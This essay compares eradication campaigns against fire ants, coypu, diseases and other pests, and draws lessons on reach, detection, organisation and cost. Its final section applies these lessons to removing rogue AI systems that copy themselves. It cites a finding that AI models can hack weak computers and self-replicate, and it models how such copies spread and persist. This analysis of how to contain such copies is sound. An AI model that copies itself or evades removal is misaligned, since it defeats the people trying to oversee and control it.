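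Even large treated blocks contained gaps. According to *The Use of Mirex in Control of the Imported Fire Ant*, the 1971 programme left out land near lakes and streams. Queens also landed on cars, trucks and trains, which took them much further than they could fly, and shipments of hay, soil and nursery plants carried whole colonies.

The bait may have helped fire ants return. Native ants compete with fire ants for food and can reduce their density, according to Extension, an online service of American universities. Mirex also killed native ants that ate the bait. A fire ant queen that landed on treated ground would then have had fewer rivals, and fire ants, which thrive on disturbed land, could have recolonised it first. This is plausible, but the other causes were probably enough to explain the return.

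Opponents of mirex argued that it persisted in the environment, poisoned marine life in estuaries and had caused tumours in tests. Some also doubted that fire ants did enough economic damage to justify using it. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency cancelled mirex's registration, which left no approved chemical for killing fire ants on farmland. The ban ended the aerial campaign but does not explain its failure, since the infested area seems to have quadrupled while crews were still using mirex. American programmes have since concentrated on control, using newer baits and the ants' natural enemies.

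### Australia's nine infestations

In 2014 Drees knew of no documented case of a successful fire ant eradication programme. By then Queensland had declared two infestations eradicated.

Fire ants had probably been in Brisbane for at least ten years before anyone identified them in 2001. Ants at the port stung a gardener so badly that he went to hospital. In the suburb of Richlands, a resident had given up gardening because of the stings, and a visitor from the United States suspected fire ants. Genetic tests showed that the ants at the two sites had arrived separately. The two infestations together covered more than 36,000 hectares, less than 0.3% of the area infested in the United States in 1958.

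The government set up a programme with more than 400 staff and A$123 million, and planned to finish by June 2006. *Eradication of two incursions of the Red Imported Fire Ant in Queensland* (Wylie, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes its method. Staff drew a boundary 2 kilometres beyond the known infested properties and baited everything inside it three or four times a year for three years. Most of the bait contained chemicals that stop young ants from developing, so the colony dies out as its workers age. Each year staff also searched the next 3 kilometres outwards. After the baiting they searched the treated area twice more.

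This worked at the port, where staff found the last nest in February 2005. They also tested the genes of every colony they sampled across Brisbane, so they could tell survivors from new arrivals, which island managers often cannot do. By 2016, no colony found since 2005 had matched the original port population.

The table takes starting sizes from the Invasive Species Council's *Red imported fire ants (Solenopsis invicta)* (2015) and Wylie and colleagues, and outcomes from the National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *How fire ants arrived in Australia*.

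| Infestation | Year found | Known size when found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Botany, Sydney | 2014 | 1 colony | Eradicated (2016) |
| Yarwun, Queensland | 2006 | 14 colonies | Eradicated (2007) |
| Port of Gladstone, Queensland | 2013 | 80 colonies | Eradicated (2016) |
| Port of Brisbane | 2001 | 470 colonies | Eradicated (2005) |
| Richlands, Brisbane | 2001 | Most of the 36,000 hectares | Continuing |

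The programme has also eradicated four later infestations, at Brisbane Airport, the Port of Fremantle and, twice, the Port of Brisbane.

At Richlands, too, eradication seemed to be on schedule by the end of 2004, and staff were finding relatively few new colonies. In June 2006 the government cut the workforce from 367 to 164 and the budget by more than half, as originally planned. The following year searchers found a landfill with an estimated 90,000 colonies, and further infestations at old mine sites outside the programme's boundary.

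The cuts made it harder to respond, but they are unlikely to have caused the problem. That many colonies could hardly have appeared within a year, so searchers had probably drawn the boundary in the wrong place from the start. An independent review in 2009 concluded that eradication was impossible with existing methods. The programme switched to suppression and containment until 2015 while it developed better ways to find nests, such as helicopters with thermal cameras.

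The infestation kept expanding, covering more than 300,000 hectares by 2015 and more than 450,000 by 2017, when the Invasive Species Council's *Red Imported Fire Ant* (2017) appeared. Pianta's *Australia is finally beating fire ants* (2026) gives 850,000 hectares.

A larger infestation also gains more area each year, because it has a longer edge. A circular infestation that spreads outwards by 4.9 kilometres in a year gains about 40,000 hectares if it starts at 36,000 hectares, and about 170,000 if it starts at 850,000.

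That speed comes from an independent 2021 review, which credited the programme with slowing the ants' spread to 4.9 kilometres a year, compared with 48 in the United States and 80 in China. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews*, the review found eradication still technically possible, but only with much more money and a major change of strategy. The public did not see the review until 2023. Pianta, of the Invasive Species Council, an advocacy group, says experts had asked for about A$200 million a year and the programme received barely a third of that.

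Federal and state governments then committed A$592.8 million for 2023–27 and set a new target of eradication by 2032. Crews now treat the outer part of the infestation first and move inwards as they clear it. In August 2026 Pianta reported that crews had begun to treat the core, and called this the turning point.

GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026), which the Queensland government commissioned, is more cautious. It rates the programme "Amber", meaning that success appears feasible but significant problems need attention. In 2024–25 crews treated 577,289 hectares, 71% of their target, but spent the whole treatment budget, so each hectare cost about A$155 instead of the planned A$109. GHD did not assess whether eradication was technically feasible, so its rating is mainly evidence about the programme's management.

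A separate Queensland programme suppresses ants in the most heavily infested areas. The Queensland Government's *Queensland further extinguishing fire ant numbers* (2026) reports an average reduction of 86% there. This should reduce stings and the number of queens flying outwards, but about one ant in seven remains.

Fire ants also keep turning up beyond the containment boundary. Since November 2023, officials have found them at three sites in northern New South Wales, and genetic tests link such outlying detections to the Brisbane infestation. Funding after 2027 remains uncertain. In *Farmers fire up over invasive ant response*, the National Farmers' Federation criticises the federal government for waiting for another review before committing more money.

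New ants are also arriving from overseas. In September 2026 fire ants appeared at a freight centre in the Sydney suburb of Enfield. The state restricted movements of soil, turf, mulch and potted plants within 2 kilometres, according to The Queenslander's *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility* (2026). In November staff found another infestation at nearby Auburn, apparently from a different source. The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026) reports that it included the state's first colony with several queens. Wylie and colleagues explain that such colonies spread mainly by splitting off new nests nearby, while single-queen colonies spread mainly by flight. Searchers can therefore use a narrower buffer around colonies with several queens, provided nobody has moved infested soil.

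### Coypu in eastern England

Fur farmers brought coypu to England in 1929, and escaped animals spread through the rivers and marshes of East Anglia, where they damaged crops and burrowed into the banks. A first trapping campaign ran from 1962 to 1965. The winter of 1962–63, the coldest in England for more than 200 years, helped the campaign, but some coypu survived. By the mid-1970s, after a series of mild winters, the population was growing again despite continued trapping, according to Shooting UK's *What happened to the coypu in England?*.

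In 1977 the government appointed a strategy group, which concluded that eradication was possible with more trappers and a clearer plan. The second campaign began in 1981 with 24 trappers and a ten-year limit.

The planners used a population model to decide how many trappers to hire. They could build one because researchers had dissected trapped coypu and estimated their ages. A two-year-old coypu killed in 1980 must have been alive in 1979, so each carcass helped the researchers reconstruct the population's size in earlier years. They could then compare changes in the population with the amount of trapping and the severity of each winter.

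A simplified example with invented figures shows why the number of trappers mattered so much. Suppose a population of 6,000 coypu would double in a year without trapping, and each trapper has a 9% chance of catching any particular animal in that year. With 24 trappers, about 10% of the animals (0.91^24) escape. The survivors then double, so the population falls to 21% of its previous size each year. In the last column, cold winters reduce annual growth from 100% to 50%.

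| Trappers | Time to reduce 6,000 coypu to one, ordinary winters | Same, if every winter is cold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | never: the population grows | 54 years |
| 12 | 20 years | 12 years |
| 18 | 8.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 24 | 5.5 years | 4.7 years |

In ordinary winters, the first seven trappers barely offset births, and only additional trappers reduce the population. Hiring 12 trappers instead of 24 would therefore take more labor overall, about 240 trapper-years instead of about 130, and would miss the ten-year limit.

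The actual coypu population fell from about 6,000 adults in 1981 to almost none by spring 1987, according to Baker (2013), who worked on the campaign. An unusual number of cold winters helped, but the first campaign had an even colder one, so weather alone cannot explain why the second succeeded.

Trapping methods also improved. Coypu live beside water, and trappers had traditionally set cages on the banks. Baker and Clarke (1988), in *Cage Trapping Coypus (Myocastor coypus) on Baited Rafts*, found that traps on floating rafts were at least 50% more likely to catch a coypu than traps on the banks. The raft traps also caught half as many other animals, which trappers had to release.

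### Paying trappers to finish the job

Trappers on a regular wage lose their jobs if they catch the last animal. To stop coypu trappers from extending their employment by leaving a few animals alive, the government promised to end the work after ten years whatever the result. It also offered them a bonus for eradication of up to three years' pay, which shrank as the deadline approached. Trappers who finished two years early gave up two years' wages, so a bonus larger than that left them better off even without another job.

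A bounty, which pays for each animal killed, creates almost the opposite incentive. In the earlier goat example, a hunter paid a fixed bounty would lose 99% of their income as the herd fell from 1,000 to ten, just as the work became most important. The hunter can then earn more by leaving some females to breed than by shooting them. BRS's *Economic Evaluation of the Role of Bounties in Pest Management* (2020) includes the coypu campaign among its case studies.

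The trappers kept working for almost two years after the population had fallen close to zero. In January 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, told Parliament that they had killed more than 10,000 coypu and that he was ending the campaign, which could have continued until 1991. He also said nobody could be certain that wild coypu were extinct (Hansard, 1989). Britain has not had an established population since.

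### Which differences mattered

Coypu and fire ants differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Comparing two fire ant infestations in the same city, at the port and in Richlands, is more informative. Staff began treating both in 2001 with the same methods. They eradicated the smaller infestation, at the port, within four years, but the larger one in Richlands is still there after 25. This is good evidence that the starting range matters, although the port also had the sea on one side and Richlands had a landfill full of undetected nests.

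The two coypu campaigns took place in the same region, so the size of the range and the animal's breeding rate cannot explain why only the second succeeded. Possible explanations include more trappers, better planning, rafts and the bonus. The bonus's effect is unknown because no comparison group of trappers worked without one, but it may have mattered most after 1987, when almost no coypu were left.

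Dispersal probably explains more of the difference between the two species than breeding rate does. A female coypu can have a litter every four or five months, and the population recovered quickly whenever trapping was too light. But coypu kept to rivers and marshes, where trappers knew to look. Fire ants can travel in potted plants, and a queen that lands in a truck can start a new infestation hundreds of kilometres from the nearest search team.

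Florida's Burmese pythons, which descend from escaped or abandoned pets, are very hard to find. Biologists estimate that searchers detect fewer than one in 100 of the pythons present in an area. With a 1% chance of detection per search, a particular snake has a 37% chance of escaping 100 searches, and searchers need about 300 searches to be 95% sure of finding it. Florida pays hunters to catch pythons and holds an annual competition, but *Python Hunting*, a law article by Stone and Stone, describes the effort as apparently "a losing battle". Some biologists fit male pythons with radio transmitters and follow them to breeding females, much as hunters follow Judas goats. This makes each search more productive, but the Everglades are far larger than Santiago Island, where hunters could see most of the goats from a helicopter.

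## What separated the successes from the failures

Florida's pythons are hard to find and live in areas that hunters cannot seal off. The campaigns that failed faced similar problems. The table compares the main cases on these and other features.

| Case | Reproduction rate | Visibility of each member | Reservoir | Main tool | Boundary | Public cooperation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
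| Smallpox | R0 of 3.5 to 7 | High: distinctive rash | None | Vaccine, one lasting dose | None, but teams contained each outbreak | Mostly good, with some coercion | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | R0 of 1.2 to 4.4 in the last areas | Low for the mild strain | None that lasted without cattle | Vaccine, lifelong immunity | Weak: herds crossed borders | Good: herders vaccinated and reported | Eradicated |
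| Malaria, 1955–69 | R0 often above 100 in Africa | Low: many carriers felt well | Dormant liver stage | DDT, weakened by resistance | Sea, for islands only | Not the main obstacle | Eliminated in some countries; worldwide campaign abandoned |
| Polio | R0 probably above 10 in northern India | Very low: type 1 paralyses 1 in 200 | No animals, but a few long-term carriers | Oral vaccine, many doses, can start outbreaks | None | Refusals and bans in some areas | Wild types 2 and 3 eradicated; type 1 persists |
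| Rodents on islands | Very high: 97% annual removal threshold for mice | Low | None | Poison bait | Sea | Usually few residents | 88% success for rats, 73% for mice |
| Goats on islands | 1.75-fold a year | High, with collared goats | None | Shooting | Sea | Usually few residents | 92% success, including other hoofed animals |
| Screwworm | Three-week generations | Low in wildlife | Wildlife | Sterile males | Narrow barrier in Panama | Ranchers had to inspect herds | Cleared from North America, then returned |
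| Fire ants, United States | Rapid spread by flying queens | Low when sparse | Untreated land | Slow-acting bait | None | Opposition to the poison | Spread further |
| Fire ants, Australia | Same | Low when sparse | Undetected nests | Repeated baiting | Weak around Brisbane | Members of the public noticed the first ants | Eight infestations eradicated; the largest remains |
| Coypu | A litter every four or five months | Moderate: known habitat | None | Cage traps | Sea around Britain | Little needed | Eradicated |

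Reproduction rate alone does not explain the outcomes. Mice have the highest removal threshold of any animal in the table, yet most attempts to clear them from islands have succeeded. Polio has a far lower R0 than malaria in Africa, yet it still circulates a quarter of a century after its eradication deadline.

Knowing where the target is and reaching all of it can partly substitute for each other. Smallpox teams could leave most of a country alone because they could find out where the disease was. Rodent teams rarely see a rat, so they put poison within reach of every rat. The campaigns against malaria in tropical Africa and fire ants in the American South could neither find all of their targets nor reach them all.

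A good enough tool can eliminate a population even when it is very hard to detect. Wild type 2 poliovirus was the hardest type to detect, but it was the first to disappear because the original oral vaccine worked best against it.

Ten cases with this many features can fit many explanations, and these ten are well known partly because they were unusually large, successful or disastrous. Databases of smaller campaigns provide a broader test.

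### Hundreds of smaller campaigns

The largest of these studies, *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013), covers 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 (78%) succeeded.

Each tenfold increase in infested area reduced the odds of success only modestly, by a factor of 1.3. A programme with a 90% chance of clearing one hectare would still have a 76% chance of clearing 10,000. Cost rose about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in area, and failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones of the same size.

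Detectability mattered much more. The odds of success were eight times higher for species that are easy to detect, usually because entomologists have a sensitive trap for them. The odds were about 15 times lower for wood-boring insects than for those that eat leaves or fruit, where people notice the damage. Having one generation a year, rather than more or fewer, made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for other factors.

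Two other studies covered campaigns against invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases. In *When are eradication campaigns successful*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) used 136 campaigns, 49% of which had succeeded, to test four factors commonly assumed to affect success: the extent of the infestation, reaction time, prior knowledge of the species and being on an island. Only the extent of the infestation had a clear effect. Of the national campaigns, 32% succeeded.

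Many of the same researchers then expanded the dataset to 173 campaigns and used software to find the factors and cutoffs that best separated successes from failures. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, found that habitat mattered most. Campaigns in man-made habitats, especially greenhouses, succeeded more often than those in natural or semi-natural ones. Area mattered most only when the researchers made the software start with factors that managers can influence. In that analysis, 67% of campaigns against infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares succeeded, compared with 33% of campaigns against larger ones. Among the larger infestations, 47% of campaigns that began within 11 months of detection succeeded, compared with 15% of those that began later.

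These cut-offs are less precise than they look. The 4,905-hectare figure is the value the software found to best divide this set of campaigns. The model correctly classified about two-thirds of the campaigns that were not used to build it, compared with the half expected from guessing. The expanded dataset also builds on the first, so the two studies do not independently confirm the effect of area.

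California's weed eradication records show the effect of an infestation's area and the work involved in eradicating it. In *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn report on 53 infestations of 18 species that the state tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The state counted a weed as eradicated after three years with no plants.

| Infested area | Eradicated | In progress | Share eradicated | Average work on projects in progress |
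|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 87% | 174 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 277 hours |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,577 hours |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 17,194 hours |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 42,751 hours |

The largest projects had cost about $4 million each, at the study's estimate of $96 an hour. In every size class with a success, the successful projects had taken fewer hours of work on average than those still in progress. Infestations that are hard to eradicate take more work and remain in progress longer, so this difference does not show that effort was useless.

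Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that eradicating a weed infestation larger than 1,000 hectares is very unlikely with realistic resources. But they studied only four infestations that large, too few to establish such a limit. If each had the same 23% chance of eradication as those in the next smaller size class, there would still be a 35% chance that none was eradicated. All three successes above 100 hectares were sparse infestations, where workers had a large area to search but less than one hectare to treat.

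Area alone also doesn't show how hard a plant is to eradicate, because its seeds can outlast it. EPPO's *Elimination of plants at the site scale* summarises research in which seed longevity, monitoring frequency and the period when plants are detectable all affected the outcome, while climate, land use and general accessibility mattered relatively little.

### What the databases leave out

Success rates depend heavily on how researchers treat unfinished campaigns. Tobin and colleagues excluded 167 programmes because they were still in progress or had an unknown outcome. Counting them all as failures would reduce the success rate from 78% to 59%. Both Pluess studies counted continuing campaigns as failures. This probably exaggerates the effect of area, since large campaigns take longer and are more likely to be unfinished.

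Another bias has the opposite effect, making area look less important. Governments rarely try to eradicate a pest that already seems too widespread, so the databases omit many large infestations where eradication would probably have failed.

The same problem can completely hide a factor's effect. Tobin and colleagues found no effect of climate, but in 95% of the programmes they could check, the target species' native climate matched that of the infested area. Few programmes target species from a very different climate, such as a tropical insect in Norway, because those species seldom need eradicating.

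Agencies are also more likely to publicise successes than failures. Researchers record different things about each campaign, which is why *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant* proposes a standard format. These studies are therefore better evidence that area and detectability matter than of how much they matter.

### Biology, organisation or early action?

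An organism's biology determines how thorough a campaign has to be, but does not by itself decide the outcome. At Garki, spraying and drugs reduced malaria dramatically but could not end it, because R0 was so high. Similar campaigns against the same organism have had different results. India eliminated wild polio while Pakistan has not, and England needed two campaigns to remove the same population of coypu.

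Biologists can also find weaknesses that make a difficult target easier to eliminate. In the 1990s a South African worm that parasitises shellfish became established on the Californian coast near an abalone farm. Volunteers removed 1.6 million large snails, its most susceptible hosts, and screens on the farm's outflow kept more worms from escaping. The worms now had too few hosts to sustain themselves, so Re fell below 1 without anyone having to find every worm. Sentinel snails showed no new infections over two years.

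The best evidence that organisation matters comes from repeated attempts in the same place, such as the coypu campaigns and those on islands that teams cleared after an initial failure. But competent organisation is not always enough. The Gough Island team broadly followed the recommended method and still left mice alive.

Databases contain almost no information about how campaigns were organised because few agencies record it in a usable form. Pluess and colleagues studied 136 campaigns but could find monetary costs for only 35% and staffing for only 15%. In the expanded study, they asked contributors to rate the coordination of their own campaigns. Contributors described it as "well functioning" in 120 of 148 replies and said there had been none in only one. About half the campaigns had failed, so either coordination rarely determined the outcome or the people involved were poor judges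 of their own coordination.

Some examples support acting early. In 1999 surveyors found a Caribbean mussel in a marina in Darwin, Australia, within six months of its arrival. Within nine days the authorities had closed the marina and poured in 160 tonnes of bleach and 54 tonnes of copper sulphate, which killed everything living there, including the mussels. By contrast, people found the invasive seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* at Monaco in 1984, but nobody called for its eradication until 1991. No campaign followed, and the seaweed spread widely.

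Eradication can also succeed without early action. Smallpox and rinderpest were ancient diseases, and rats had lived on South Georgia since the days of sealing ships. Delay matters most while a population is still spreading. Once rats have filled an island, waiting another decade does not increase the area to clear. Pluess and colleagues found a similar pattern in the expanded dataset, where the chance of success fell quickly after about four years but stopped changing after 50.

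Even a prompt response can come too late if the species was detected late. Brisbane's authorities acted soon after identifying fire ants, but the ants had probably been there for at least ten years. Where the arrival date was unknown, the Pluess studies measured reaction time from the first record. In the study of 136 campaigns, 74% had begun within a year by this measure, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect. Early detection may therefore matter more than the study's result for reaction time suggests.

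On the overall evidence, early action mattered less than biology and organisation. Acting early keeps the affected area small, but a campaign still needs a tool that can reach every member of the population and an organisation that uses it properly until the end.

### How quickly a campaign has to find cases

A campaign can reduce Re by finding more cases, by finding them faster, or by immunising people beforehand. Suppose each case would infect R people, spread evenly over ten infectious days, where R already allows for immunity. If health workers find a share f of cases and isolate each one after t infectious days, then

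Re = R × [1 − f × (1 − t/10)].

The table shows how soon they must isolate the cases they find to keep Re below 1.

| R before containment | If they find every case | If they find 90% | If they find 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8 days | 7.8 days | 6 days |
| 2 | 5 days | 4.4 days | impossible |
| 5 | 2 days | 1.1 days | impossible |
| 10 | 1 day | impossible | impossible |

When R is higher, workers must find a larger share of cases and isolate them sooner. However fast they work, they must find more than 1 − 1/R of cases, the same critical fraction as before. Where prior immunity held R at 1.25, smallpox teams could miss half the cases and still take most of a week to isolate the others. At an R of 5, they would have had to find more than 80% of cases and isolate them within two days.

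If polio workers isolated only the one in 200 infected people who become paralyzed, they could stop the spread only where R, the average number of people each infected person infects, was already below about 1.005. Vaccinating contacts raises this limit because it can prevent infections that would go undetected, but it helped far more against smallpox than it does against polio.

When an invasive pest is detected late, the main difference is that it occupies a larger area. An infestation that spreads outwards at a steady speed covers four times the area after ten years that it did after five. Eradicating it at ten years would cost about 1.8 times as much as at five, based on the relationship between area and cost that Tobin and colleagues found. That may justify spending heavily on traps to detect pests early, even though the traps usually catch nothing.

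### Did California ever eradicate its fruit flies?

The Mediterranean fruit fly, or medfly, lays its eggs in more than 250 kinds of fruit. Trappers caught medflies in southern California in 1975, and after a spraying programme they found no more until 1980. The eradication programmes of 1980–82 cost about $100 million, but medflies turned up every year from 1986 to 1994. The authorities then began releasing up to 500 million sterile medflies a week around Los Angeles.

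Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey (2013) conclude in *From trickle to flood* that at least five species of fruit fly, including the medfly, are established in California despite more than 250 emergency eradication projects. They mapped 11,386 flies of 17 species, found at more than 3,348 locations since 1954, and based their conclusion on the pattern of repeated captures. Officials generally treated each reappearance as a new introduction, perhaps in a traveller's fruit. In UC Davis' *Medfly and other fruit flies entrenched*, Carey says the findings definitively refute that explanation.

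Repeated captures alone do not confirm that tropical fruit flies are established. *Ultra-low, cryptic tropical fruit fly populations* (2014) summarises a published reply that makes this argument and adds that recurrence does not explain where the flies occur. The reply favours models based on how temperature and other conditions affect the insects. Repeated captures in one neighbourhood could come from a hidden population or from fruit that residents regularly receive from the same infested country. Genetic tests can help distinguish the two sources if they differ genetically, as they did for Brisbane's fire ants.

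The official evidence of eradication is also weak. Under international practice, a government can declare most pests eradicated after two or three generations without a detection. If traps had only a 5% chance per generation of catching a fly from a tiny population, they would stay empty for three generations 86% of the time. Governments also have a financial reason to favour the reintroduction theory, because trading partners may restrict fruit from places where the flies are established.

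The question is unsettled, but a programme that releases sterile flies indefinitely is control by Bomford and O'Brien's definition, whether it suppresses residents or newcomers. The dispute also affects the statistics, because the arthropod database includes 56 programmes against the medfly and 40 against the oriental fruit fly. If all 96 were false successes, the overall success rate would fall from 78% to 59%. That is an extreme case, because many of the programmes were outside California.

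### Checklists of eradicability

Disease experts and pest managers have drawn up similar lists of conditions for eradication. Dowdle's list for diseases requires an effective way to stop transmission, a practical test for the infection, and no lasting reservoir outside humans. It also requires political and financial support.

Besides their technical conditions on access, removal rate and immigration, Bomford and O'Brien set three others: managers must be able to detect the pest at low densities, the discounted benefits must exceed the costs, and the social and political setting must allow the campaign. Veitch and Clout also list proper planning and a commitment to finish. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, likewise require that weeds be removed faster than they increase at every density.

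These lists are better at identifying hopeless campaigns than at predicting success. The American fire ant campaign failed the immigration test, and so did malaria eradication in any single African district. In 1988, polio seemed to pass Dowdle's biological tests. It had no animal reservoir, laboratories could identify the virus, and the vaccine had already eliminated it from many countries. But a yes-or-no checklist did not show how many doses Indian children would need or whether vaccinators would be able to enter Waziristan.

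Some conditions are also hard to judge beforehand. Wild buffalo looked like a possible reservoir for rinderpest until researchers showed that the virus died out in them. A planner who insisted on meeting every condition might have rejected the rinderpest campaign, which later succeeded.

Past failures can also make planners too pessimistic. Bomford and O'Brien wrote that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from any continent. Yet Brazil had removed *Anopheles gambiae* by 1940, although the mosquito had been there for only about ten years and was arguably not yet well established.

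### The economics of the last cases

Controlling a disease saves a little money for every case prevented, but much of the financial return from eradication comes only when no cases remain and countries can stop vaccinating. The last cases are the most expensive to prevent, but a campaign that stops before preventing them loses that return.

Suppose an eradication campaign costs $100 million a year more than control for ten years and, if it succeeds, saves $100 million a year forever after. At a discount rate of 3%, the extra cost is worth $853 million today and the savings $2,480 million, so the campaign saves money on average if its chance of success exceeds 34%. If it takes 40 years, the extra cost is worth $2,311 million and the savings only $1,022 million, so it loses money even if success is certain. This leaves out the value of preventing illness, which could justify the cost by itself.

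A campaign can repeatedly look worth finishing even if it was a poor investment overall. Planners in year 30 who believe that ten more years will be enough weigh only future costs against the benefits, as they did at the start, because they cannot recover the money already spent. Their decision depends mainly on whether this estimate is more reliable than the earlier ones. Polio planners have faced this problem since they missed their target of eradication by 2000.

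The economist Scott Barrett describes worldwide eradication as a weakest-link problem, in which the country least able to eliminate a disease determines whether every country gets the full benefit. In a hypothetical case, ten countries would each save $50 million by ending vaccination, and nine have already eliminated the disease. The tenth would have to spend $120 million to gain $70 million, so it has no financial reason to finish.

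The other nine could cover its $50 million shortfall and still gain $400 million between them. But each would prefer the others to pay. This is one reason international campaigns run short of money near the end, as the smallpox programme nearly did in Ethiopia.

Subsidies work when the obstacle is cost, as it was in Ethiopia. They are less useful against polio in southern Afghanistan, where the main obstacle is access.

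## Removing AI systems that copy themselves

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of any person or organisation. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, form distributed populations, so removing them is a closer precedent for removing rogue AI than campaigns against rats or viruses.

### The Conficker worm

The Conficker worm infected up to 15 million Windows computers after it appeared in November 2008, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Microsoft had released a patch against it four weeks earlier. But the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A new version released in December could also spread through USB sticks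 and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm was hard for owners to remove because it disabled Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocked security companies' websites.

Conficker's author wanted to control the infected computers remotely. Every day, each machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The author needed to register only one of these addresses, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, the body that coordinates web addresses, formed the Conficker Working Group to do so. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them. It largely succeeded, although earlier errors had let the author install the new version on nearly a million machines.

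Members of the group told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the network, and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. The command addresses gave defenders a central target, but the worm could survive and spread without them. Millions of machines stayed infected, and some members doubted that cleaning them all had ever been realistic.

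### Six years of cleaning up

The Conficker Working Group controlled many of the addresses that infected machines tried to contact, so its servers could record which machines were still infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records to track the Conficker worm in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. The worm's author had abandoned it by then, so the decline in infections mainly reflected how fast people cleaned or replaced their machines.

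In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year, with a median of 37% and a range from about 23% to over 50%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At 37% a year, reducing a million infected machines to one would take 30 years. It would take 53 years at 23% and 20 years at 50%.

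Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up cleanup. Germany's centre identified infected customers, alerted them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with such centres cleaned up faster. If the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap between the two groups of countries at least as large as the one observed 54% of the time.

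Only a few countries had centres, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker had happened before the centre opened in 2010. Still, even the fastest declines were far too slow to eradicate the worm within a few years.

Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because the working group had already made it fairly harmless. Donors lost interest in yaws and malaria for similar reasons. But a machine that still had Conficker was vulnerable to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses where researchers detected GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also showed Conficker. When they compared addresses day by day, which reduces errors from addresses being reassigned, the overlap was 6%.

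In many countries, the Conficker worm declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it could infect. People with infected machines were therefore less likely than others to upgrade, just as polio vaccinators tend to miss the same children each time. Two North American internet providers told researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

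Infection rates peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in countries with low rates, after allowing for differences in technological development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which would otherwise protect them. Finland, which had organised notification and clean-up since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

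Conficker has outlasted most of the computers it first infected. CyberScoop cites a security company's count of more than 2.5 million infections in 2017, although that figure is not comparable with the earlier estimates. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes specialists finding old infections in the Windows systems that run industrial equipment, where updating the software, the usual remedy, is much harder. Some companies are monitoring these industrial networks for the first time in years.

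### Re for AI copies

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers that can be copied like any other file. To make a working copy of itself, an AI system has to put this file on a computer with suitable chips and run it. Air, Volkov and colleagues found in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that some AI models can already break into weakly defended computers and set up working copies of themselves, which can then do the same.

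For AI copies, Re is the average number of new copies that each running copy starts before someone removes it:

Re = copies started per month × months of survival.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy starts two new copies a month and survives for an average of two months. Re is then 4. To bring it below 1 by removal alone, defenders have to cut average survival to less than half a month. They could instead prevent more than three-quarters of the copying, for example by patching the computers that copies would break into. Three-quarters is also the critical fraction for a disease with an R0 of 4.

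The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies at different survival times if each still starts two new copies a month. It assumes that suitable hardware is unlimited and that every copy always faces the same risk of removal.

| Average survival | Re | Copies after one month | Time until one copy is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 | 4,500 | never: the population grows |
| 1 month | 2 | 2,700 | never: the population grows |
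| 15 days | 1 | 1,000 | never: the population stays level |
| 12 days | 0.8 | 600 | 14 months |
| 7.5 days | 0.5 | 140 | 3.5 months |

### Hardware as habitat, stored weights as a reservoir

The habitat of the most capable AI models is specialised chips, whereas Conficker could run on an ordinary home computer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, but running it takes only a few. But most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. If their owners cooperated, defenders could search or switch off much of the habitat without visiting millions of homes.

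This advantage could shrink. Smuggled chips leave few records, and some governments may refuse to reveal what their military data centres hold. More efficient models may also run on cheaper hardware, which would increase the number of machines that could host them. As with polio, the success of a worldwide removal could depend on the least cooperative country.

Stored weights are a reservoir because anyone who keeps the file can start the model again, just as someone could recreate smallpox from its published genome. A search for running copies would miss a file on a disconnected drive, which uses no power and sends no messages. Similarly, treatment that clears malaria parasites from the blood can miss those dormant in the liver. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

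Suppose 1,000 people have stored a model, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each person's copy. The chance that they delete every copy is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Even if a government deleted them all, Barnett thinks it might not be able to prove this to other governments. He rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse.

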